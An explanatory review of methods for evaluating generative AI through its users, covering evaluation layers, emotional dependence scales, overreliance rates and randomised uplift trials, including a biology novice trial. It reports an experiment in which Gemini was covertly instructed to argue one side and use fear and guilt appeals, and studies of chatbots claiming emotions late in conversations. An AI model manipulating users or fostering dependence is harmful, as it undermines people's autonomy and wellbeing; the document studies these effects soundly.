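# Human-Interaction Evaluations of Generative AI: Measuring Effects on the People Who Use It

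## What it means to evaluate a generative model through its users

A human-interaction evaluation studies people using an AI system to measure how they use it and how it affects them. Most tests of AI examine the system alone. For example, a researcher can measure a chatbot's error rate by asking it a fixed list of questions and counting the wrong answers. To learn whether people come to believe the chatbot's errors, the researcher can ask a group of people what they believe about a subject, let them discuss it with the chatbot and then ask again, while a comparison group reads about the subject elsewhere. The error rate alone cannot show how many people the chatbot misleads, because it might make many mistakes that nobody believes or a few that almost everyone does.

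A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text, images or sound and uses them to produce new material. Chatbots use large language models, which produce text. The user types a message and the model generates a reply based on the conversation so far, so the user's own words help shape the output. The makers can't know in advance what a given user will want, since people use the same chatbot for help with homework, taxes and marriage.

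### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) sort evaluations into three layers according to what they examine. Capability evaluations test the AI system alone and judge it by its outputs, human-interaction evaluations examine the people using the system, and systemic impact evaluations examine institutions, the economy, society or the environment. The approach comes from safety engineering, where engineers once assessed a whole process by checking each component for its own failures and adding up the results. That method works for hazardous materials in a confined setting, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because harm can then arise from the combination.

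Misinformation is the worked example. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often the system produces factually wrong output, and can check its statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts. But some false output is harmless, such as a video of a scuba-diving cat, which hardly anyone will take for real. Whether an output deceives anybody depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the application labels synthetic material clearly. So at the human-interaction layer, the evaluator measures whether people can tell that a passage is false and whether their beliefs shift after reading it. Such studies can also find problems that a count of false outputs would not reveal. Earlier research on warning labels suggests that marking some items as fake makes the unmarked ones look more accurate, and a public used to fakes may begin to dismiss genuine evidence.

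At the systemic layer, the worry is that people will lose trust in shared sources of information. An evaluator can survey a population's trust in the news media or estimate how much false synthetic material is circulating. The outcome depends on factors outside any conversation with the model, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions that people listen to.

The layers are ordered by how much context each takes in. Weidinger and colleagues rank no layer above another and expect evaluators to work on all of them at once. Until many people have adopted a system, however, researchers can only forecast its large social effects.

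The boundaries are also gradual. Adversarial testing, in which people try to coax harmful output from a model, measures capability if the evaluator records the output, and something about human interaction if the evaluator records how much trouble the testers had. Experiments on whether ChatGPT makes writers more productive observe individuals at work, yet Weidinger and colleagues also count them as evidence about economic impact. A finding that a chatbot serves some groups of users worse than others may foreshadow unequal effects across a society. The opinions of people who label training data also affect the model's behaviour, so influence runs in both directions. In doubtful cases, what a study measured is a better guide to its category than whether people took part.

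### Ways of studying users

For the human-interaction layer, the same framework names three families of method: behavioural experiments, user research and passive monitoring of use.

In a behavioural experiment, researchers work under controlled conditions and vary one thing, such as whether a chatbot presents itself as a person. Experiments are the best way to show that a system or feature causes a change in people, and they can reveal the psychological mechanism. They also suit general-purpose systems, whose eventual uses nobody has settled. But a tightly controlled session may be unlike anything people do at home. Participants are often educated people from rich democracies. An experiment with few participants can also miss a small effect that would matter across millions of users.

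User research starts from a particular product. Researchers interview people, survey them, ask them to talk aloud while they work, or give different users different versions of a feature and compare the results. They learn what people try to do with the product, which is often quite different from what the designers intended, and whether it works equally well for different groups. The findings may not apply to other products. Companies have mostly done this research to improve what they sell, and they seldom publish it.

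Passive monitoring means observing how people use a system without intervening, often through the records it keeps. It captures real behaviour over long periods. Researchers have used transcripts to trace emotional attachment to companion chatbots and, in an earlier case, tracked changes in the skill and style of Go players who had practised with an AI teacher. Monitoring rarely establishes the cause of a pattern, because several explanations may fit the same records. To choose among them, researchers usually need an experiment, or at least a survey of the same users.

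### The case against static tests

Evaluations at the human-interaction layer are scarce, and most safety tests score single responses to prompts that researchers wrote beforehand. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these static evaluations miss what it calls interaction harms, which are harms to a user that arise through exchanges with a system, often repeated ones, and may not be visible in any single response. Examples include emotional dependence on a companion chatbot and overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

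They also argue that harmful behaviour may be what they call compositional, meaning that each reply looks benign but the repetition does harm. Several hundred warm messages, for example, may change how a person makes decisions, even if no single message is remarkable. Harmful behaviour may also be emergent, appearing only after several turns. Their evidence comes from a study of human-like behaviour in language models, such as claiming to have emotions or a relationship with the user, which found that such behaviour appeared disproportionately later in conversations. The study supports the claim that testing only opening replies will miss some of what a model does. Because language models played the part of the users, it is weaker evidence that harm accumulates in people, which only repeated measurement of people could establish.

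They also object that using a standard list of prompts assumes all users are alike. Real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond to these differences. Researchers have found models that refuse dangerous requests at different rates depending on who appears to be asking, and that produce more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English. A model's average score over one set of prompts hides this variation, and may not reflect how the model responds to someone who has just disclosed a crisis.

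Their remaining objection is that static tests measure a model's outputs even when the harm is an effect on the user. They accept that classifying the text is enough for toxic or illegal content, but finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it influenced anyone.

A large experiment has since supported this, at least partly. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds of them discussed public policy, personal finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they left out that instruction and told the model not to deceive. In the policy conversations,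 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative technique with the explicit instruction, and 8.8% did without it. An automatic test that counted techniques would have rated the first version more than three times as bad as the second. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how far people changed their beliefs or actions on policy questions.

This does not prove that the techniques are harmless, because a non-significant difference may still be real, and explicit instructions did have more effect on some of the finance and health measures. But the experiment does undermine the habit of judging a model's influence by how often it behaves badly. Ibrahim and colleagues allow for cheaper tests that score only the model's behaviour, once experiments with people have linked that behaviour to an effect. The manipulation results suggest that experiments will sometimes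 find no such link.

Adding people to a test does not necessarily make it interactive. If a hundred raters each read one reply and mark it as friendly or offensive, the evaluation is still static by Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, because it follows neither a conversation nor a change in anyone over time. The raters score the model but are not themselves studied. An automatic test can count as interactive if it simulates a user who adapts as the conversation goes on. A recent example is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations, each scored by a language model. The models avoided the harms on its list in 53.1% of evaluations. Despite its name, the benchmark does not measure anyone's wellbeing. By the layers described above, it is a capability evaluation, though it covers more of a conversation than a list of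 questions can.

### Harm to the user and harm to others

Studies of users also differ in whom they are meant to protect. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish three situations. A user may deliberately use a model to hurt others, for instance to plan a biological attack. A user may be harmed by their own use, like a person who relies on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. Or a user may unintentionally harm a third party, like a manager who trusts a model's biased judgement and rejects a qualified applicant.

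The distinction changes how to read a result. Suppose that people with access to a chatbot complete a laboratory procedure more successfully than people without it. This is a benefit if the user is a student, but a danger if the procedure is a step towards a weapon. Researchers often use the term "human uplift study" for a trial or similar study of how access to AI changes what people can do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies in fields from biosecurity to education. The word "uplift" presupposes improvement, although the change may be zero or negative. In the manager's case, the applicant suffers the harm, but researchers can still detect it by studying the manager's decisions.

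### Trials, control conditions and validity

Most of these questions are about cause, which is hard to establish by observation alone. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought it out, or something else, such as a recent move to a new city, may have led to both. Such a survey is an observational study, in which researchers record what people do and how they fare without deciding who uses the system. It can show that two things go together, and it is often the only way to study long-term use, but it cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

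A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people to conditions at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition.

The control condition is what the comparison group uses or does in place of the AI system, and the meaning of the result depends on it. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore shows what conversation with the model added to one-sided reading, not how the model compared with no information. The model had relatively little effect on health questions, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the cards were presented as reviews from focus groups. Participants may have found these unusually convincing,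 which would narrow the difference between the two groups.

A randomised trial can also contain observational findings. Akbulut and colleagues checked which manipulative techniques were associated with changes of belief, and found that people whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. The model's instructions were assigned at random, but the techniques that appeared in each conversation were not. Appeals to fear may put people off, or the model may have made more of them when a person was already resisting.

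Researchers judge how far to trust such studies by their validity, and three kinds of validity matter most here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the standard definitions to studies of AI.

A study has construct validity if its measures and conditions represent the concepts it claims to study. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, dependence or skill. If researchers score "writing quality" by word count, a wordy chatbot will appear to improve everybody's writing. The manipulation study faced a subtler problem, because the outcome looks the same whether a trick or a good argument changed a person's mind. The researchers therefore called their measure of changed beliefs and actions "persuasive efficacy" and avoided claiming that it measured manipulation alone.

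Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between groups can be attributed to the AI system. Random assignment provides much of it at the start, but later events can weaken it. Members of the control group may use a chatbot on their own phones, which is called contamination. If people who struggle drop out of one group faster than the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The company that makes the model may also update it partway through the study.

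External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. A trial with no flaws on the other two counts may still describe only an hour's work by paid volunteers, using a model that its maker has since replaced. The manipulation study covered three countries partly for this reason. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. However, those comparisons pooled the conditions and did not compare each country's chatbot users with its own control group. They show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the model's influence varied by country.

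## Turning a feared harm into a measurement

Most feared harms cannot be counted directly. Weidinger and colleagues divide the task of measuring them into steps: evaluators choose a target, find something observable that stands for it, measure that, and judge the result against a standard. Researchers call finding the observable stand-in operationalisation, and it is easy to do badly. For example, one test for harmful stereotypes in language models measured which pairs of words a model associated, but its list included "Norwegian" and "salmon", which is not a harmful stereotype.

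Ibrahim and colleagues propose that, before measuring anything, researchers write down how they think the model's behaviour leads to the effect on the person. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a useful running example because people mean different things by it.

### Naming the harm

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o every day for four weeks. They defined emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people and "problematic use" (compulsive use with bad consequences) separately. These distinctions matter because a person can be lonely around other people, and someone who talks to a chatbot for hours may not mind when it goes offline.

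Users often mean something else by dependence. Between June and August 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 what dependence on a chatbot meant to them. They described using it constantly and for everything, saving time, and delegating their learning, decisions and sometimes feelings to it. Of the 74 who called themselves dependent, only five used chatbots for companionship. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT and a person who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it have different problems, and a single "dependence" score would not distinguish between them.

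The LLM-D12, a questionnaire about dependence on language models, has separate scores for instrumental dependency and relationship dependency. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) gives the wording. People rate statements such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" for instrumental dependency and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" for relationship dependency.

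### From the model's behaviour to the person

A chatbot that is too warm might harm its users through a series of steps. The developer trains or instructs the model to be affectionate, so its replies validate whatever the user says. The user feels understood and starts turning to the chatbot first when upset. They then confide less in friends, lose the habit of coping in other ways, and become distressed during an outage. Any of these steps may be missing in practice, since plenty of people might enjoy the warm replies and still call a friend.

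Once researchers write down how a chatbot's replies might lead to distress, they know to vary the replies and measure the distress, and they know where to look if they find no effect. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to text chat, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a voice instructed to be emotionally engaging. They then used automatic classifiers to check how each version had behaved. On average, 42.7% of the engaging voice's messages were empathetic, against 28.5% of the neutral voice's, so the instructions had worked. But the share for text was 47.4%, so by this measure text was warmer than the engaging voice. The instructions changed both what the voices said and how they sounded, so either could explain a difference in users' dependence between the two voices.

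### Choosing what to observe

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the possible measures into four kinds:

- The user's psychological state, usually from a questionnaire. Their example is a published scale of regret about decisions.
- Behaviour during use, such as how many questions people put to the model or how long they wait between them.
- Behaviour after use, such as whether people donate money when the model has recommended it.
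- The quality of what the person and the model produce together, such as the accuracy of a summary.

The questionnaire is the main measure of emotional dependence, because the definition is about feelings. Researchers can use conversation logs to check whether someone comes back more often, or at three in the morning. After the study, they could see who keeps using the chatbot unprompted, or count how often participants contact their friends. Joint output is less useful here, though an outsider could judge the plans people make with the chatbot to resolve a quarrel.

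The conditions of a study can spoil a behavioural measure. Fang and colleagues asked participants to converse with a chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes, so the average mostly reflects people doing what they had agreed to do. The heaviest user's nearly 28 minutes a day is probably better evidence of how strongly the chatbot draws people in, but few participants came close to that.

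### Building a questionnaire scale

A scale is a set of statements or questions whose answers researchers combine into one score. Using several items helps because people's odd interpretations of any single item tend to cancel out. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, such as "I have nobody to talk to", which people rate from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Fang and colleagues used an eight-item version. According to *Depression and loneliness in Jamaicans with sickle cell disease*, scores on this version have a correlation of 0.91 with scores on the full scale (1 would be a perfect correlation).

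Dependence scales are newer and often adapted from existing scales. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* used part of a scale about close human relationships, with AI in place of the partner and the wording checked by five experts. This method is quick, but it assumes that depending on a chatbot feels much like depending on a romantic partner.

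Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, started from users instead. They interviewed 52 people with an emotional connection to a chatbot, grouped the answers into themes, and turned the themes into 51 statements. Researchers deliberately start with too many statements, and Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales for Health, Social, and Behavioral*, recommend at least twice as many as the final scale needs. Three experts then rated each statement for relevance and clarity. One objected that "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" combined the AI's sincerity with its caring, so the researchers rewrote it. They also dropped two other statements. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, advise a further check,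 which is to try the wording on 5 to 15 people like those who will answer it, since experts may miss what ordinary users find ambiguous.

Next, Chen and colleagues gave the remaining 49 statements to 673 Chinese users. They excluded the people who saw AI as a tool or an assistant and split the other 474 at random into halves. On the first half they ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. This left 20 statements in four groups: emotional realism (the sense that the connection is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The same grouping fitted the second half's answers acceptably.

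A scale also has to be reliable, meaning that its scores are consistent. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A high alpha partly reflects the number of items in a scale. Twenty items with an average inter-item correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.90, while eight such items give 0.77. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* shows the same pattern in a real scale, with alphas of 0.89 to 0.94 for the 20-item version and 0.84 for the eight-item one. Chen and colleagues' scale reached 0.905. Alpha doesn't show whether the same person would get the same score next month. Researchers can learn that only by giving the scale twice, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Translated scales also need to be validated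 again. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested the LLM-D12 on 387 users and ended up with an 11-item scale.

Validity is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues compared groups that ought to differ. People who called the AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. This is only mildly reassuring, since the same person supplied both the label and the score. Scores also correlated more strongly with the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily minutes of use (0.27), which is better evidence, though users reported those figures themselves as well. The researchers had to remove every reverse-scored item, where agreement would indicate a weaker bond, because those items formed a separate cluster. As a result,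 people who tend to agree with any statement will appear attached.

A dependence scale can pass checks like these and still give low scores to people who seem dependent. The 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not fit how users understand dependence. But few of these people used chatbots for company, so their low scores on the emotional items may be correct. They also tended to disagree with "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which is more puzzling. Perhaps they felt that they depended on chatbots about the right amount.

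### When answers and behaviour disagree

Researchers can often check people's reports against logs of what they did. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found that people's accounts of their media use rarely match the logs, and that scores for problematic use match them even less well. The errors go in both directions. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that about 60% of TikTok users estimated their viewing time roughly correctly and nearly all the rest overestimated it, but about two thirds of those who misjudged how often they used the app underestimated it.

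Random errors would mostly blur the results, but these errors may be related to the outcome. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which lonelier and more depressed people were less accurate about their own use. If lonely people exaggerate their hours, a survey will link heavy use to loneliness even where the logs would show no link. The choice of measure can change the answer. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone tracking with self-reports from 495 adolescents. Average social media use was 1.64 hours by tracking and 1.44 hours in self-reports covering the past year. Only the past-year self-reports were correlated, weakly, with internalising symptoms such as anxiety and low mood.

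However, logs shouldn't be treated as the truth, because they record time spent, and even heavy use doesn't amount to distress. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, which covered low-income schools in France, found that questionnaires predicted students' outcomes better than a behavioural task did. One explanation is that a task captures a single performance, often the person's best, while a questionnaire captures how the person usually is. For dependence, asking people about their distress comes close to measuring it directly. People are less reliable when reporting how long they spend with a chatbot or whether it speeds up their work (programmers have felt faster with AI while working more slowly).

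### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Emotional dependence has no answer key. Advice often does, and a user who is attached to a chatbot may also follow its advice too readily, which researchers can measure by counting. The overreliance rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user follows. The underreliance rate is the share of its correct answers that the user rejects. Here is an invented case with 100 yes-or-no questions:

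| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Neither can be worked out from the overall agreement rate of 90%. Someone who followed nine answers in ten without reading the questions would have the same agreement rate, but overreliance of 90% and underreliance of 10%. The user in the table follows correct answers more often than wrong ones, 95% of the time compared with 70%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this ability to tell good advice from bad as the core of appropriate reliance, and warns that high agreement with an accurate system may be mere compliance.

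*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some researchers skip both rates and compare how accurate people are with the model and without it. The user in the table gets 82 answers right, 76 by following the chatbot and 6 by rejecting its wrong answers. If the same user would have scored 70 alone, the chatbot looks like a success, but the comparison doesn't show the 14 errors the user accepted.

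The rates in the table also don't show that the model changed anybody's mind. To test that, researchers have to collect the user's answer before they reveal the model's advice. Suppose the user began with the same wrong answer as the model on 10 of the 20 questions that the model got wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the two already agreed. On the other 10, the user began with the right answer and gave it up 4 times. Measured on those 10 questions alone, overreliance is 40%, although the final answers are the same as before.

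Rates also vary with the situation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help (underreliance). But when one AI system backed a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. The 1.7% is not comparable with the 70% in the table because the denominators differ.

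### Judging the result

A high overreliance rate does not by itself establish harm, because the number of mistakes a user accepts also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and the user follows 70% of its errors, the user accepts 14 mistakes. With a better model that is wrong on only 5, the same rate would lead the user to accept three or four. Whether that is tolerable depends on the stakes, which are higher for drug doses than for trivia, and on how much work it would take to check the answers.

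Whether an effect is harmful also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classifies outcomes by whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. By that standard, the same advice can help a novice and harm an expert. Similarly, dependence on a chatbot that takes up their evenings may leave someone with close friends worse off, but it may benefit a housebound person with nobody to talk to, even if losing the chatbot would be very upsetting. Chen and colleagues designed their scale to be neutral about whether such bonds are good or bad. People with stronger bonds also reported more benefits, such as meaning and optimism, from talking to the AI (a correlation of 0.53). That result would be hard to interpret if the scale presumed harm.

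Researchers then have to choose a comparison, which might be the same person a month earlier, life without a chatbot, a less warm chatbot or a human counsellor. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. They could compare their versions with one another, but a change across all of them over the four weeks might have come from the holidays or the season. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any effect of that week. The average baseline score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left much more room for scores to rise than to fall.

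Finally, someone has to decide what score is too high, because factor analysis does not supply a cut-off. The company that sells the chatbot has an interest in a lenient threshold. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such thresholds need to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

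In another invented case, 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month. It lowers loneliness by 0.1 points on the four-point scale for 900 of them and raises it by 0.9 points for the other 100, who were isolated to begin with. The reductions and increases each total 90 points, so the average effect is exactly zero. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot "had no effect on loneliness", even though it affected all 1,000 people.

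To find the 100, researchers need to have measured isolation beforehand. They can then compare isolated people who got the chatbot with isolated people who did not, but they can't work out the effect on each individual, because nobody lives through the same month both with and without the chatbot. Because this comparison has a tenth as many participants, its margin of error is about three times as wide. Comparing heavy users with light users can't replace it, because the researchers did not assign hours of use at random.

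Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests where there is nothing to find will produce one on average. Milton and colleagues, who computed 80 correlations with self-reported dependence, applied a correction that in effect divides the threshold by 80, to about 0.0006. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes it easier to miss a small group in real trouble. The traits that would identify such a group may also be sensitive, and Weidinger and colleagues note that measuring them can conflict with people's privacy or put communities at risk.

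An evaluator who finds a clear effect in a subgroup must still decide how much weight to give it. Judging the chatbot by its average effect assumes that slight relief for nine people cancels out a much larger increase in loneliness for the tenth. An evaluator could instead count how many people end up above some level of loneliness, or give extra weight to those who were worst off at the start. With the invented figures, a chatbot that passes on the average could fail under either of these approaches, so it is best to choose the approach before seeing the data. Sometimes a developer can avoid the trade-off by changing how the chatbot responds to the people it harms, if the study was designed to identify them.

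## Randomised trials of AI use and what weakens them

A randomised trial can test whether access to an AI system changes a chosen measure. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran a trial to test whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory biology. Models were already beating specialists on written tests. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who described its lessons for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such scores raised the fear that a beginner could use a chatbot to make a dangerous virus, but the tests did not measure whether beginners could act on the advice in a laboratory.

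### From recruitment to estimate

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, aimed for 160 participants and enrolled 153. About four fifths were undergraduates. Everyone took four hours of training in using language models before finding out which group they would join.

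An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For the control group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups had a well-equipped laboratory, low-risk materials and very little instruction.

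Three of the five tasks, called the core tasks, modelled the main stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the sessions began, the researchers publicly registered their primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so that they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people assessing their work did not, because the samples were coded and the two groups' samples were mixed together. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task because the supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic. This late change is less worrying because they did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not pick a mark that favoured either.

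Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky people can swing the result.

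These rates include 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, whom the researchers kept in their assigned groups. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, guards against the bias that uneven dropout can introduce. On one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The P value was 0.059, meaning that a gap at least this large in the models' favour would occur about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. Among regular attenders the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. Despite the lower P value, this comparison is less protected against dropout bias, and the outcome is one of several the researchers tested without adjusting for the number of tests.

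Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the language-model group than of the control group succeeded. Someone who fails an early step also misses the later ones, so the 22 comparisons largely reflect the same people getting stuck and are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that the language-model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

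The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to predict the results in advance. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' medians were 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were 8% and 16%. The virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, with or without a model. The superforecasters came closer on both rates but still expected the models to double the success rate. The differences between these groups of forecasters could easily be due to chance. The forecasts are still useful, because without them anyone could have claimed afterwards that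 the result was obvious.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the approximate number needed in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate expected without AI and *p*₂ the rate expected with it. *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is. For a test that looks for effects in both directions, it is 1.96 at a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 at 0.005. *z*₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% power.

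Suppose researchers expect AI to raise success from 5% to 20%. The part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.16, or 0.2075. Dividing by the square of the difference, 0.0225, gives 9.22. At the 0.05 threshold, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, and multiplying the two gives about 72 people per group. The same calculation for other invented rates, all at 80% power, gives these figures:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
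|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 72 | about 123 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | about 730 |
| 40% | 80% | about 20 | about 33 |

The last two rows both describe a doubling of the success rate, but detecting the first takes more than twenty times as many people. The difference in percentage points affects the required sample size most, because the formula divides by its square. Doubling a low success rate adds only a few points, which are hard to distinguish from chance.

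Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates than they got. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish the core tasks, so they calculated that they needed about 75 people per group for 90% power. They used a one-sided test for improvement, which needs fewer people than a two-sided test but can't establish that AI made things worse. If the forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% had been right, the study would have needed about 115 people per group to meet the same standards.

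Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the researchers estimated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial would therefore probably have missed a real doubling. The lack of a significant difference is good evidence against the rise to 40% that the researchers had planned for, but only weak evidence against a smaller rise that might still matter for security.

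### Choosing tasks, comparisons and people

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but doesn't help if the trial compares the wrong things. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of a study of 16 practitioners, describes the problems those practitioners had met and the remedies they proposed.

Several interviewees worried about whether their tasks were realistic. One, who was running a cybersecurity study, doubted that its practice environments resembled the networks real attackers face. Another pointed out that researchers can study only a limited set of routes to a harmful outcome, so finding no effect on one does not rule out an effect on others. The biology trial, for instance, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and presented the stages as separate exercises. The interviewees suggested that organisations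 build shared libraries of tasks, measure progress on parts of a task as well as the whole, and ask specialists in advance how well the tasks represent the real activity.

They also suggested recording beforehand what a result would imply for the real world. Parry and colleagues did something similar when they asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their view, even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk, because someone who wants to cause an outbreak faces other obstacles too.

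Choosing a control condition is harder for AI than for most drugs, because there is seldom a natural "nothing" to compare it with. One interviewee gave the example of trials of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which measure its effect relative to the autocomplete and other aids programmers already had. A control group with no AI, as in the biology trial, shows what language models add to the older internet, although ordinary searches now often return AI-written answers. A company deciding whether to release a new model may want to know what it adds to the models people already have. But if every trial uses last year's model as the comparison, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no trial detects. The proposed remedy is for researchers to describe what the AI system replaces, agree on standard control conditions for common settings, and choose a comparison that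 suits the decision the trial is meant to inform.

Trials often recruit whoever is available instead of the people the question is about. Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they study students or professionals, whose motives are different. One interviewee who was studying legal work used law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Natural experiments are one solution. Companies often release a product to some users before others, and if the order is unrelated to the users' abilities, researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. This lets them study real users at little extra cost, but not malicious ones.

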